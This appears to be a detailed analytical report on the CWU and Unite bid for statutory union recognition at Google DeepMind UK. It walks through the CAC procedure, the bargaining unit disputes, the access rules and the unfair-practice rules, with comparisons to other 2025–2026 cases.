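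How the discussion of the group ended would affect what the unions could do next:

- If the two sides agreed on a bargaining unit but not on recognition, the unions could apply to the CAC for the agreed unit.
- If they agreed on nothing and the unions kept to their original proposal, the unions could apply for the unit in the letter of 5 May.
- If the unions changed their proposal during the talks and Google did not agree to the new version, they would have to send a fresh request and wait at least another ten working days.

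The last of these makes compromise risky for a union. If the unions had offered to leave out senior managers and Google had still refused, the unions would have had to restart the procedure to apply for the smaller group. Google could then have responded with a new offer to negotiate. A cautious union will therefore discuss changes to the bargaining unit informally and keep its written proposal unchanged until the employer agrees to a different unit.

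There is no public sign that the DeepMind unions sent a second request. If they did, and Google refused it outright or did not answer, the request must have reached Google by 28 October for the unions to apply on 12 November.

### From July to November

Much less is known about the talks after the first meeting. Neither side has published an account of how many meetings followed, what each proposed or when the talks ended. Acas keeps what it hears confidential, and both sides had reason to be discreet while an agreement was still possible. The best evidence is what employees told Steinhorn for an article published after the unions had applied, but it concerns management's general response to the union more than the negotiations.

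According to those employees, DeepMind first tried to discourage support by claiming that unions were undemocratic. Steinhorn wrote that the argument "fell flat" because unions exist to negotiate for as many people as take part. This is a weak reply, because most of the staff had not voted on the bid and a recognised union would negotiate for them whether or not they had joined. A better reply is that the statutory procedure tests whether the union has majority support before the CAC can order recognition.

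The employees said that the company had since begun to argue that staff had a legal right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and not over which contracts or technologies they worked on. (Steinhorn's phrase is "holiday pay and hours", which looks like a slip.) The company may have put more weight on this argument as the months passed, but Google had already described the request in the same narrow terms on 20 May, in its first public answer.

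Steinhorn also reported that management had been "timid" about opposing the union, especially after Sofia Liguori spoke out. Liguori, a theoretical physicist and DeepMind researcher, had taken part in the union drive. She resigned because she believed the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated systems that can decide to kill within seconds. She also published her employment contract, which barred her from making negative comments about DeepMind for the rest of her life. By December the company was considering changing that clause in existing contracts.

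The employees thought the bad publicity had made managers more cautious and more willing to give ground. They may be right, but the only concession described in any detail is the possible change to the contracts, which Steinhorn attributes to Liguori's campaign and not to the talks. Google had not moved far enough on recognition for the unions to call off their application. A company might also be cautious for legal reasons, since threatening staff over a recognition bid can lead to a complaint to the CAC.

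Google has said little about these months. In its public statements in May and its reply to WIRED, it said that it valued direct dialogue with employees, had followed the normal procedure and had sent suitable people to the meeting. By that account, the talks were a routine stage that had not yet reached the main question. The union complained in July that Google was not treating that question seriously, which could also be true.

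Staff differed on how much pressure they could put on the company. In earlier interviews with Fortune, which Nolan cited in May, current and former Google employees said that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their position since 2018, when protests led Google to abandon Project Maven. A DeepMind researcher hoped that a union could restore some of that influence through a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. By December the people Steinhorn interviewed were more confident. They pointed out that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, that the company worries about losing them and that it had not laid anyone off in years.

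These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first group was describing Google's workforce in general and the second a few hundred specialists in a field where skilled people are scarce. But the staff's bargaining power may not last, and some wanted to unionise before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. Computer Weekly reported in May that DeepMind staff were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work expected to improve products such as Gemini. In December Liguori said that AI companies could not afford strikes, though she added that she was not suggesting one was close.

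### Why the unions waited

The unions applied on 12 November, exactly 21 weeks after the first day they could have applied without an extension. The simplest explanation is that both sides thought an agreement was possible and kept talking. They may have formally extended the negotiation period, or the unions may have waited to apply. The guidance sets no general deadline for applying once the period has ended.

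By waiting until after 30 October, the unions also gained a fixed electorate and earlier access to the workers, which the April rules did not offer. They had known since July what the government proposed for access. Neither union has given this as its reason for waiting, but an application 13 days after the rules changed is unlikely to be a complete coincidence.

The delay also gave Google longer to hire people who would count in the electorate, and the unions may have lost a protection because of it. The April rule that stops an employer from blocking a bid through an agreement with a non-independent union covers only a union that applies within 20 working days of the end of the negotiation period. If that period ended on 17 June, the protection ran out on 15 July. It would still have applied on 12 November only if the two sides had extended the negotiations until at least 15 October. There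 is no sign that Google signed an agreement with a non-independent union, so losing the protection probably did the unions no harm, but another union that waits too long to apply could be blocked by one.

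## The November 2026 application and the tests for accepting it

On 12 November 2026 the CWU and Unite applied to the CAC for recognition at Google DeepMind, after talks with the company produced no agreement. WIRED saw the application, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's report. If the unions succeed, they will bargain for roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles".

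The two sides disagreed about how the talks had gone. John Chadfield of the CWU said that staff had "been ignored" and that management had passed the matter to human resources and labour relations people, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had acted in good faith from the start and had listened "to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed".

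Neither statement has much bearing on whether the CAC accepts the application. The CAC checks that the unions kept to the time limits for the talks, but does not judge how seriously anyone took them. Google has not said how many staff oppose a union. That number would matter in a ballot, but it has not mattered at the entry stage since April, when unions stopped having to show that a majority would probably support them.

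The organisers emailed all UK staff on the day of the application. They said they expected a ballot in the coming months and urged staff to vote in it. They wrote that they wanted a union, collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They also hope staff at other AI companies in Britain, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, can copy their approach.

### What the unions asked the CAC to do

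Panels make the decisions of the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), and ministers have no say in them. Most of the deputy chairs who usually lead these panels are judges or lawyers. A minister who wanted to help either side at DeepMind could try to change the rules, but could not tell the panel how to apply them. Bot Mutiny is therefore mistaken when it says the staff had "asked the government to intervene" and calls the CAC "a government body". The mistake is understandable, because the CAC's website describes it as a tribunal of the Department for Business and Trade.

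The same account describes the application as a request to confirm that the unions have enough support to "trigger a unionization ballot". Neither applying nor acceptance triggers a ballot, because the bargaining unit must be settled first and the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) may recognise a union with majority membership without a vote. The CAC's *Part 1 Application Form*, in a version that predates the April changes, more accurately describes an application as asking the CAC to determine whether the proposed unit is appropriate and whether the unions have majority support in it. A ballot is one way to establish that support.

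Anyone at DeepMind can already join a union. Contrary to the report, the application does not have to succeed for them to "qualify for union membership".

### Why the October rules apply

The unions sent their request in May and applied in November, and the rules changed in between. The Central Arbitration Committee's new guidance covers applications received from 30 October 2026, so it covers the unions' application. The guidance does not require a union to repeat a request it made before the rules changed.

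If the unions had applied two weeks sooner, on 29 October, they would have had neither the fixed electorate nor the earlier access to staff, and Google would not have had to send the CAC a list of workers at the start.

### The entry tests

The CAC must reject an application that fails any of the acceptance tests, however strong the union's support. The table shows how each test applies to the DeepMind case.

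| Test | What is publicly known | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The union made a valid written request and observed the time limits | The unions wrote on 5 May and applied six months later; the letter is not public | Pass, if the application is for the same unit |
| The application is on the right form, with the request and any reply from the employer attached | The application is not public | Pass |
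| The union sent the employer a copy of the application and its supporting documents | Not public | Pass |
| Each union holds a certificate of independence | Both are long-established independent unions | Pass |
| The employer, with any associated companies, has at least 21 workers | Google UK had about 7,000 staff in 2024 | Pass |
| At least 10% of the unit are members | Neither union has published a figure | Very probably pass |
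| Joint applicants will cooperate, and will bargain together if the employer wishes | The two unions have campaigned together at Google since 2024 | Pass |
| No union is already recognised for anyone in the unit | Google said in May that it recognised none; no agreement has come to light since | Pass |
| No other union has a competing application | None has come to light | Pass |
| The CAC has not accepted an application from the same union for substantially the same unit in the past three years, and the union has not lost a ballot there in that time | The outcome of the November 2025 application is not public | Probably pass |

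Some of these tests are formalities, but a careless union can still fail them. The CAC will reject any application without the request letter and the employer's response, if there was one, according to its notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. The DeepMind unions therefore had to attach their letter of 5 May and Google's reply of 19 May. Requiring a certificate of independence, which shows that a union is not under an employer's control, keeps staff associations run by management from using the procedure.

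The Central Arbitration Committee accepted most applications in the year to March 2026, as it had in previous years, and unions then still had to produce evidence of likely majority support. The DeepMind application looks stronger than most on size and cooperation. The main doubt is whether it describes the same group of people as the request did.

### The bargaining unit in May and in November

The application must cover the same unit as the request, unless Google agreed to a different one. In May, Fortune described that unit as around 1,000 staff tied to the London office. By November, the press was describing a unit of about 1,000 people in product-focused roles.

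That sounds like a narrower group, because a unit of product staff might leave out the many DeepMind researchers whose work is not closely tied to any product.

If the unit did shrink, the application is valid only if Google agreed to the smaller unit during the talks or the unions sent a new request for it. No such agreement or request is publicly known.

More likely, the unit stayed much the same and "product-focused" is a loose summary. Leaving out the researchers should have cut the headcount considerably, but it was still about 1,000. The organisers wrote to all UK staff about the ballot, which would be odd if many of them could not vote. Steinhorn's December figure of 1,200 people in London is also higher than the May figure. The main reason for doubt is that WIRED had seen the application, so the phrase may reflect the application's wording. The phrase could, for example, be shorthand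 for a unit that leaves out support departments such as legal and finance.

The panel has both documents and can compare them. Under the Central Arbitration Committee's guidance, the panel may let a union clarify its description if this does not materially alter the group the union was trying to define. The unions could probably explain that "UK employees" includes someone who works for the London office from home in Edinburgh, but they could not use a clarification to drop the researchers.

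If the panel finds a mismatch, the unions will lose time but can still try again, because a rejection does not start the three-year bar. Suppose a corrected request had reached Google on Friday 27 November. The unions could have applied again on 14 December if Google refused outright, or on 14 January 2027 if it offered another round of negotiation. The new application date would also have meant counting everyone Google had hired into the unit since 12 November.

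### The list of workers

The CAC received the application on 12 November, so that is the application day. Within five working days of being notified by the CAC, Google must send a list of everyone in the proposed unit on the application day, with each person's name, date of birth and job category. It must also return a form on which it can dispute any of the entry tests. If the CAC gave notice on 12 November, both were due by 19 November. The deadline may have been slightly later, because CAC staff check that an application is complete before they notify the employer.

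After that, Google must tell the CAC about anyone who leaves the unit but not about anyone who joins, so the list can only get shorter. Google is unlikely to withhold the list, because doing so could ultimately lead the CAC to declare the unions recognised.

The CAC tells the unions how many workers are on the list and which job categories they belong to, but it does not show them the list itself, and it destroys the information when the case ends. The total will still help the unions, which have so far had to rely on estimates of 1,000 to 1,200 London staff. It will also show how Google interprets the unit, since a total far above 1,200 would suggest that the company had included people the unions did not have in mind.

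### Counting the members

The unions need 100 members in a unit of 1,000, or 120 in a unit of 1,200. Members of either union count towards the total. The application should state how many members the unions have in the unit, so Google has probably seen the figure even though the public has not.

The unions would still pass at either size if only half of the roughly 300 London staff reportedly seeking to join the CWU in 2025 joined and stayed. If all 300 did, the unions would pass even in a unit of 3,000. Google therefore could not defeat the application at this stage by arguing that the unit contains a few hundred more workers, although a larger unit would make majority support harder to reach later.

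If Google disputes the unions' figure, the panel will ask its case manager to compare the list of workers with the unions' list of members in the unit. The case manager reports the numbers but no names, and both sides can comment before the panel decides. If a union does not supply its list, the panel can draw an inference against it.

The CAC treats both lists as confidential, so Google does not find out who has joined. This matters at DeepMind, where the employees who spoke to WIRED in November did so anonymously because they feared a backlash. However, the application and anything a union submits with it must also go to the employer, so the CAC advises unions to leave out names and addresses.

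### Google's agreement with Prospect

Prospect announced its access agreement with Google on 2 November, days after the new right of access took effect and ten days before the DeepMind application, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the agreement lets the union speak to employees across the UK.

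The agreement covers about 7,000 people, according to Good News For The UK's *Google UK signs agreement allowing Prospect union to access workplaces* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story. That is roughly Google UK's whole workforce, so the agreement very probably covers DeepMind's staff. The summary describes the deal as giving them "a direct channel" to discuss matters such as pay, flexibility and the deployment of AI, but that channel is for talking to Prospect, not for negotiating with Google.

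Brightmine's *Reform of trade union laws* explains that one purpose of the new right of access is to facilitate collective bargaining. But access only gives a union a way to reach workers. Unlike recognition, it does not give the union authority to negotiate their terms, and Google could give several unions access at once.

If Google had recognised Prospect instead, for even one worker in the unit, the CWU and Unite could have lost their route to the CAC. An agreement that let Prospect negotiate disciplinary procedures across Google's UK offices, but not pay, hours or holidays, would have been enough. The exception that took effect in April would not have helped the CWU and Unite, because Prospect is an independent union.

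The same risk appears to last until the panel accepts the application. Google could still recognise Prospect, or any other independent union, for some of DeepMind's staff while the panel is deciding. There is no sign that it plans to, and Prospect would have to cooperate. Prospect, Unite and the CWU all belong to the TUC, which has rules meant to stop its member unions from competing for the same workers.

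Prospect could also have blocked the bid without Google's help, by applying for recognition itself. When two applications overlap by even one worker, the CAC checks whether each applicant has the required 10% membership. If only one does, its application goes ahead and the CAC rejects the other. If both do, the CAC must reject both applications.

This rule spares the CAC from choosing between unions, but it can have perverse results. A union with 10% of staff as members could block one with 45%, and neither would be recognised. Before applying, Prospect would have had to send Google a request and wait at least ten working days. It would also have needed to recruit quickly, unless it already had members at DeepMind. No such request or application is known.

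The CWU and Unite avoided this problem between themselves by applying jointly. Unions that apply together must show that they will cooperate in a way that keeps bargaining stable, and that they will negotiate jointly if the employer wants them to. Otherwise Google might face one pay claim from the CWU and a different one from Unite. Joint applications can succeed at this stage. Law360's *FCA Employee Unions Win OK To Pursue Recognition* reports that a panel let two unions proceed with a joint application covering almost all staff at the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms.

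### When the decision was due

The panel's ten working days for deciding whether to accept the application ran out on Thursday 26 November, unless it extended them.

No decision had been found by early December. The CAC announces each application it registers and lists the year's cases together in *CAC outcomes*, but no page for the DeepMind application had been found either. The CAC may have extended the period, or the application may have taken longer than usual to register. The CAC returns incomplete applications to the union, which could cause such a delay, but there is no evidence that this happened here.

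Panels extend their deadlines often enough that a missed date means little. In a 2019 case, the panel first moved its deadline from 14 June to 28 June to check the union's membership and hear comments on the result. It then took until 12 July to consider the evidence, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision*.

Two cases from early 2026 give a better idea of how long decisions take now. The Central Arbitration Committee listed an application by the union United Voices of the World concerning WGC Ltd on 30 January and posted the acceptance decision five weeks later, on 6 March. An application by Unite at the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical research, took longer. The committee listed it on 9 February and posted its decision on 24 April.

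A similar wait at DeepMind would put the decision somewhere between mid-December and late January. The decision could come sooner, because both of those applications began when unions still had to prove likely majority support. But the panel may need time to settle the description of the unit, and it will need more if Google challenges the membership figures.

### Why acceptance starts the three-year bar

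Until the panel accepts the application, the CWU and Unite can withdraw it and apply again at any time. Acceptance starts the three-year bar. If the panel accepts the application in December 2026, the bar will last until December 2029, even if the unions withdraw a week later. If they then lose a ballot, the three years will run from that defeat, so a loss in May 2027 would extend the bar to May 2030.

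The bar probably starts at acceptance because the employer's obligations grow at that point. Google would have to give the unions details of the jobs and workplaces in the unit, and the unions could seek access to the staff. Without a bar, a union could use those rights to campaign, withdraw when it saw it was going to lose, and begin again a few months later.

The drawback for unions is that they have to apply before they know exactly whom they would represent, because the parties or the CAC settle the final bargaining unit only after acceptance. Passing the 10% test is also weak evidence that they would win a ballot.

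The new list of workers makes this decision somewhat easier. Before the panel rules, the unions will learn how many people Google has put in the unit and can compare that number with their own membership. If they have 450 members in a unit of 1,000, they have good reason to continue, but if they have 110, they might do better to withdraw, ask Google for the kind of access it has given Prospect, and spend a year recruiting.

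The CAC decides whether two units are substantially the same. The CWU's defeat at the Apple shop in Cambridge, for example, stops it from applying again for much the same staff there, but not from applying at another Apple shop. The DeepMind unions would be unlikely to avoid the bar by removing a few job titles from their description. They could probably still apply for the whole of Google UK, of which DeepMind is only a small part, but they would need about 700 members to pass the 10% test. The bar would not apply to Prospect, which could seek recognition at DeepMind itself.

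## Deciding who is covered and how the unions may reach them

If the CAC accepts the DeepMind application, Google and the unions will have 20 working days to agree the bargaining unit. If they fail, the panel will have another ten to decide it. During this stage, the unions can also ask to reach staff through letters sent by an independent person and through meetings under an access arrangement. They must make each request within five working days of acceptance.

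The dates below assume, as an example, that the CAC gives notice of acceptance on Monday 14 December 2026.

| Step | Time limit | Example date |
|---|---|---|
| Google sends the unions and the CAC details of the jobs and workplaces in the proposed unit | 5 working days | 21 December |
| The unions ask for letters and for access | 5 working days, with no extension | 21 December |
| The two sides try to agree the unit and the terms of access | 20 working days, which the CAC can extend or cut short | 14 January 2027 |
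| The CAC decides whatever they have not agreed | 10 more working days, which the CAC can extend | 28 January 2027 |

Deciding a disputed unit would probably take longer. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2026) concerns the news company Politico and the National Union of Journalists (NUJ). The panel accepted the union's application on 5 January and ruled on the unit on 27 April, 16 weeks later. A lawyer's illness had delayed the hearing by nearly eight weeks, but the case would have overrun the basic timetable even without that delay. At the pace of the Politico case, a ruling on the DeepMind unit would come in the spring of 2027.

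After acceptance, Google must first list the categories of worker in the proposed unit, their workplaces and the number in each category at each workplace. The CAC should already have told the unions the total number of workers and their job categories, so the new information is the number in each job at each workplace. If Google does not supply these details, the unions can ask the panel to skip the negotiations and decide the unit within ten working days. In 2025, Sapphire Technologies failed to supply the information about a technical team in Glasgow that the CWU wanted to represent. The panel went straight to a decision and upheld the CWU's unit, according to the CAC. The union won recognition 15 weeks after it applied.

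### The test for a bargaining unit

The panel first decides whether the unit the unions proposed is appropriate, and must take into account any alternative Google suggests when making that judgment. If the unions' unit is appropriate, the panel must adopt it, even if Google's is better. Otherwise, the panel chooses a different unit.

In the Politico case, the NUJ relied on a 2002 ruling about Kwik-Fit, where the union wanted a unit covering London and the company wanted a national one. The Court of Appeal held that the CAC should look at the union's proposal first, and that the proposal needed only a "comparatively modest level of appropriateness". This gives the unions at DeepMind an advantage, because they chose the unit that the panel has to test.

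The most important factor is whether the unit is compatible with effective management. The Central Arbitration Committee also has to consider the following, but only so far as they do not conflict with effective management:

- the views of the employer and the union
- existing national and local bargaining arrangements
- the desirability of avoiding small, fragmented units
- the characteristics of the workers in the unit, and of any other employees the panel thinks relevant
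- where the workers are located

Panels have rejected the argument that no unit is compatible with effective management, because the procedure assumes that workers may bargain collectively if most of them want to. The NUJ quoted a legal handbook, *Harvey*, in which the narrower question is whether the unit would be sensible and workable for settling pay, hours and holidays. The unit does not have to be the one that suits management best.

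The panel usually holds a hearing if the evidence conflicts. The bargaining unit must be defined precisely, because the definition determines who can vote in any ballot and nobody can change it later in the same case. The guidance suggests that naming the excluded jobs can help, as in "all workers except" followed by a list of posts.

### Three possible units at DeepMind

Neither side has published its arguments about which workers the bargaining unit should include. In July Google said only that the two sides first needed to define the group. The arguments below are this report's own analysis, except where they come from another case.

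The unions' best argument for covering all DeepMind staff in London is that the laboratory is a recognisable part of Google, with its own head, its own kind of work and most of its British staff in one city. Google itself referred to "Google DeepMind UK employees" when it answered the request in May.

Google's strongest argument would be about pay. If it sets salary bands, bonuses and share awards for the whole company, negotiating separately for about one employee in six or seven would split a single system, and two engineers in the same grade could end up on different terms. Politico made a similar argument about pay across several countries, and the NUJ replied that the company already adjusted salaries to local markets. The unions at DeepMind could add that the test is whether bargaining can coexist with the pay system, which Google would still run.

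Google could also say that a DeepMind unit would fragment its workforce. The NUJ answered that objection by citing a 2017 ruling on the supermarket chain Lidl, where the unit was the warehouse staff at a single depot. The union argued that the legal concern is several groups bargaining separately in one company. A DeepMind unit would be the only one at Google UK, so the objection would depend on the risk that others would follow. That risk is greater now that Prospect can recruit in Google's offices.

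A unit of **staff in product-focused roles** would be easy to defend if DeepMind already had separate product teams with their own managers and job titles. Google would object that research and product work are hard to separate. Someone who works out a new training method may spend the next month building it into Gemini, and the panel would need to know whether that person belonged in the unit. Of the three units, this one looks the most open to criticism as fragmented, because it could divide people who share a manager and a pay scale.

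**All of Google UK.** Google could argue that one employer with one set of terms should have one bargaining unit, and point out that the same unions campaigned for recognition across the company in 2024. The unions could reply that more than one unit can be workable, and that the panel should consider Google's proposal only if it rejects theirs. Arguing for this unit would also be risky for Google, because it would be telling a tribunal that all 7,000 or so of its British staff could sensibly bargain together, and a union could cite that in a later application.

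On the public evidence, the panel will most likely choose a bargaining unit that roughly matches DeepMind's London staff, perhaps without some managers and support departments. The panel could decide differently if Google proves that DeepMind has little separate management in Britain, which only Google can do.

### How the unit could decide the case

If the unions had 300 members at DeepMind, the number of London staff who were reportedly seeking to join the CWU in 2025, their position would depend heavily on which other staff the panel included in the bargaining unit.

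| Unit | Workers | 300 members as a share | Members needed to pass the 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| London DeepMind staff, lower estimate | 1,000 | 30% | 100 |
| London DeepMind staff, higher estimate | 1,200 | 25% | 120 |
| All of Google UK | 7,000 | about 4% | 700 |

Members of the two unions elsewhere in Google UK would also count in the largest unit. The unions have recruited across the company since 2024 but have not published a total, so their true share could be higher than 4%. They would need 400 members outside DeepMind to reach the threshold.

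These percentages matter after acceptance because the CAC repeats the 10% test if the final unit differs from the one in the application. It also checks again for existing bargaining agreements, competing applications and the three-year bar. These tests apply even if both sides agreed to the change. In the Central Arbitration Committee's *Validity Decision* (2026), the transport union RMT had agreed a unit with Telent, a technology services company, but the panel still had to decide whether the application was valid. It ruled on 30 July, nearly 12 weeks after the union applied.

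A smaller unit can also cause a union to fail. Only members inside the final unit count, so a union has to know where its members work as well as how many it has. If the panel cut the unit to 500 product staff and only 40 of the 300 members worked among them, the unions would have 8% membership.

The repeat test uses the workforce on the day of the application, so Google could not lower the unions' share of members by hiring. The guidance sets no similar cut-off for joining a union, which suggests the unions can still raise that share by recruiting people who were already in the unit on 12 November.

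If the panel chose a larger unit and the unions failed the repeat test, the DeepMind bid would end before any staff had voted. The unions could not apply again for the original DeepMind unit for three years, because the CAC had already accepted an application for it. The bar would not cover the new unit, so if the panel had chosen all of Google UK, the unions could apply for that once they had enough members.

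### Managers and the Wikimedia case

The CWU is already in a dispute over a bargaining unit at another technology employer. Its technology branch, UTAW, is seeking recognition for the UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs Wikipedia. Safeguard Global formally employs them on the foundation's behalf, as an "employer of record".

UTAW sent its request on 24 June 2026. It said in *UK Wikipedia Workers seek union recognition* (2026) that a substantial majority of the foundation's UK staff were already members. Safeguard offered to negotiate, and the two sides met with an Acas mediator on 31 July. The union applied to the CAC on 6 August, the first day the timetable allowed.

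The disagreement is about seniority. UTAW proposed a unit of all UK staff Safeguard employs for Wikimedia. On 18 August Safeguard proposed leaving out every manager, the legal counsel and the human resources associates, because they might have a conflict of interest in bargaining. The staff group, Wiki Workers United, answered in *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) that managers are subject to the same conditions as their colleagues and should have a say in them. The group also said that Safeguard had misunderstood how Wikimedia sets those conditions. According to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, the argument also concerned staff who handle confidential information.

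The Central Arbitration Committee's *Future CAC Hearings* (2016), a page the tribunal updates regularly, listed a Zoom hearing on the unit for 29 October. Wiki Workers United expected the decision by 20 November. No decision was known by early December.

Politico and the NUJ had a similar argument earlier in the year. They agreed to leave out seven of the most senior editorial posts but disagreed about six other editors. Politico said these six appraised and disciplined the reporters, knew confidential plans and would face divided loyalties in a strike. Its agreement with a union in the United States already excluded managers. The NUJ replied that the editors could ask for pay rises for their teams but did not decide them. The editors graded each reporter from 1 to 5 in an annual review, and human resources used the grades to set pay. The NUJ later announced that the two sides had reached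 a recognition agreement.

No general rule includes managers in a bargaining unit or excludes them. The handbook that the NUJ quoted suggests looking at whether a manager can discipline the team, has a role in the employer's side of bargaining or has significant influence over the team's pay. Job titles matter less than what people do. In the Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2025) on Sapphire, the panel upheld the CWU's proposed unit, which included engineering and security managers.

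The same questions would apply at DeepMind, where a senior researcher may guide several colleagues without controlling their salaries. The Politico arguments would give the unions a good case for including a team leader who writes appraisals that someone else uses to decide pay. The case would be weaker for a director who sets the team's budget, or for the human resources staff who would prepare Google's negotiating position.

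Excluding managers would probably not defeat the DeepMind application by itself. If the unit fell from 1,000 to 850 and the unions lost 30 of their 300 members, their share would rise from 30% to about 32%. The Wikimedia case is therefore a useful guide to arguments about managers, but it is of little use on the larger question at DeepMind of whether to count the rest of Google UK.

### Letters to staff

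Once the CAC accepts the application, the unions can ask it to appoint a "suitable independent person" to send their material to the workers. The request form comes with the acceptance decision. The unions have five working days to return it, and the CAC has no power to extend the deadline.

Google would then have ten working days to give the CAC the names and home addresses of everyone in the unit. The CAC passes these to the independent person, who posts the workers any material the unions supply. The unions never see the addresses, and Google does not learn from the process who is a union member.

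Google would have to include people who had joined the unit since 12 November on the mailing list and keep adding new starters, although none of them could vote. If the panel changed the unit, Google would have to send a new list.

The unions would pay for all of this and have 15 working days to settle the bill. They can keep the cost down by printing their own leaflets and can challenge the bill at an employment tribunal. The service runs until the case ends or the CAC appoints someone to conduct a ballot. That person can then send out further union material.

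Letters are most useful where a union has no other way to reach people, as in a warehouse with several shifts. The DeepMind organisers emailed all UK staff on the day they applied, but a letter to someone's home would still be useful, because it does not depend on a work account and an employee can read it without worrying who else might see it.

### Meetings at work

An access arrangement lets union officials meet the workers to explain the application, ask for support and hear their views. Within the same five working days, the unions would have to notify both the CAC and Google that they wanted one. A union that misses this deadline cannot ask for access at the ballot stage, so the DeepMind unions would be wise to prepare both requests before the panel rules.

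Until 30 October, unions had to wait until the ballot stage to meet staff on site. Earlier access gives a union more time to persuade staff and the employer more time to respond.

The CAC first helps the two sides to agree terms of access and may suggest that they go to Acas. If they cannot agree, the panel decides what access, if any, is appropriate. If the bargaining unit is also in dispute, the panel tries to deal with both issues at one hearing. It hears the arguments about the unit first, but does not announce its decision on the unit before hearing those about access. At DeepMind, the two sides might therefore have to prepare both for meetings with 1,000 people in one office and for meetings with 7,000 across the country.

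The arguments over access at DeepMind are likely to be practical. The unions would probably want private meetings in working hours, with an online option for people at home. Google could reasonably ask them to stay out of areas where staff handle confidential research. It would have more trouble justifying having a manager in the room, because people who fear a backlash are unlikely to speak freely in front of one. Google has already let Prospect recruit in its offices under a different right of access, so it would struggle to argue that union visits are unworkable in principle.

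Both sides must keep to the arrangement. Google must not punish or threaten anyone for attending a union meeting, or make an unreasonable offer that is likely to keep people away, such as an afternoon off for staff who skip it.

### Unfair practices

From the day the CAC gives notice of acceptance, neither side may use an unfair practice to influence the outcome. The Schedule lists these:

- dismissing a worker, or threatening to
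- disciplining a worker, or threatening to
- subjecting a worker to any other detriment, or threatening to
- offering a worker money or something of value to vote a certain way or not to vote
- making an "outcome-specific offer", such as a bonus that depends on the CAC refusing recognition
- coercing a worker, or trying to, into revealing whether or how they will vote or have voted
- using undue influence on a worker, or trying to

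These rules do not cover what either side did before acceptance, so they would not apply to the months of talks at DeepMind. Other laws already protect workers from punishment for joining a union.

The October changes made complaints easier to prove. A union or employer used to have to show that the practice had changed, or was likely to change, how somebody voted or intended to vote. According to Hill Dickinson's *Trade unions*, the CAC now need only decide whether the practice occurred. If a manager offered a researcher £5,000 to abstain and the researcher voted anyway, a complaint might have failed under the old rule because the offer had no effect, but it should succeed under the new one.

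The complainant still has to prove what happened and why. A manager who dismisses a union supporter for an unrelated reason has not used an unfair practice, and motive is often the hardest thing to prove. The easier test therefore helps most with bribes and open threats, because the words used usually make their purpose clear.

Either side can complain up to the fifth working day after voting ends. The panel then has ten working days to decide, but it can extend that period. The sanctions become heavier if a party ignores an order.

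| Failure | What the CAC can do first | What the CAC can do if the failure continues |
|---|---|---|
| Google withholds names and addresses for the letters | Order it to supply them | Declare the unions recognised |
| Either side breaks the access arrangement | Order it to put this right | Declare recognition if Google is at fault, or refuse it if the unions are |
| Either side uses an unfair practice | Order it to limit the damage, call a new ballot, or both | Declare recognition if Google is at fault, or refuse it if the unions are |

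If an unfair practice involves violence or the dismissal of a union official, the panel can make a declaration without first issuing an order. Otherwise, it gives the party a chance to comply with an order first. Before making any declaration, the panel must also wait until the bargaining unit is settled and valid, since it cannot recognise a union for an undefined group.

These declarations decide the case without a vote. The justification is that a fair vote may no longer be possible, and that a fine would mean little to a company the size of Google. The result may still seem harsh on workers who did nothing wrong, since they could lose a union they wanted because its officials broke an order, or have one they opposed imposed because their employer did. The panel does not have to use the power, even after repeated breaches, and a careful employer can easily avoid it by obeying the first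 order.

### What Google may tell its staff

The law does not require an employer to stay neutral, and the list of unfair practices does not forbid argument. Google may therefore use meetings and emails to tell its staff that it would rather deal with them directly, that a union would slow decisions down or that they should vote against recognition. Google spokesperson Tom Hewett said in November that the company respected employees' right to make "an informed decision" about joining a union, according to Bot Mutiny.

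The arguments employees described to Steinhorn fall within these limits. Managers may say that unions are undemocratic, even if the claim is weak. They may also say that statutory bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays, which is correct unless the parties agree to add more. The CAC does not check the accuracy of union letters either, so each side's main remedy for a misleading claim by the other is to answer it.

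A prediction becomes risky when the employer controls whether it comes true. "We think recognition would make us less flexible" is an opinion, but "If you vote for the union, we will move your team to California" sounds like a threat. Google can continue its normal pay round, but a rise that depended on the unions losing would be an outcome-specific offer. Even an unconditional rise would invite a complaint if Google announced it without explanation a week before the vote.

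Undue influence is harder to define, because it depends partly on who is speaking. A speech to the whole office is less likely to count as undue influence than a private conversation with a line manager, who may control someone's next promotion. If that manager asked how a researcher meant to vote and then mentioned that the company sponsors the researcher's visa, the conversation could look like coercion even without an explicit threat.

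The UK government has revised its code of practice to help both sides judge such cases. Its *Draft Code of Practice* (2026) was meant to replace a code that had applied since October 2005. Ministers changed the draft after a consultation that ran from February to April, according to *Government publishes response to consultation on access and unfair practices* (Brennan and Mitchell, 2026). Under the revised code, Google does not have to suspend ordinary appraisals or discipline during the case.

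Staff who oppose the unions can campaign too. The duty to avoid unfair practices falls on the employer and the unions, so a researcher may circulate a petition against recognition. It would be different if managers organised the petition and pressed people to sign it.

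## Recognition with or without a ballot

Once the bargaining unit is settled, the CAC must decide whether most of the workers in it want the unions to negotiate for them. If more than half of them belong to the CWU or Unite, the CAC must declare the unions recognised without a ballot, unless one of three exceptions applies. Otherwise, it must hold a ballot.

A ballot is much more likely at DeepMind than recognition without one. To avoid a ballot, the unions would need 501 members in a unit of 1,000, or 601 in a unit of 1,200, far more than the about 300 staff reportedly seeking to join the CWU in 2025. The organisers also told staff in November to expect a ballot, which they would have had less reason to do if most of the unit had already joined.

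### When membership is enough

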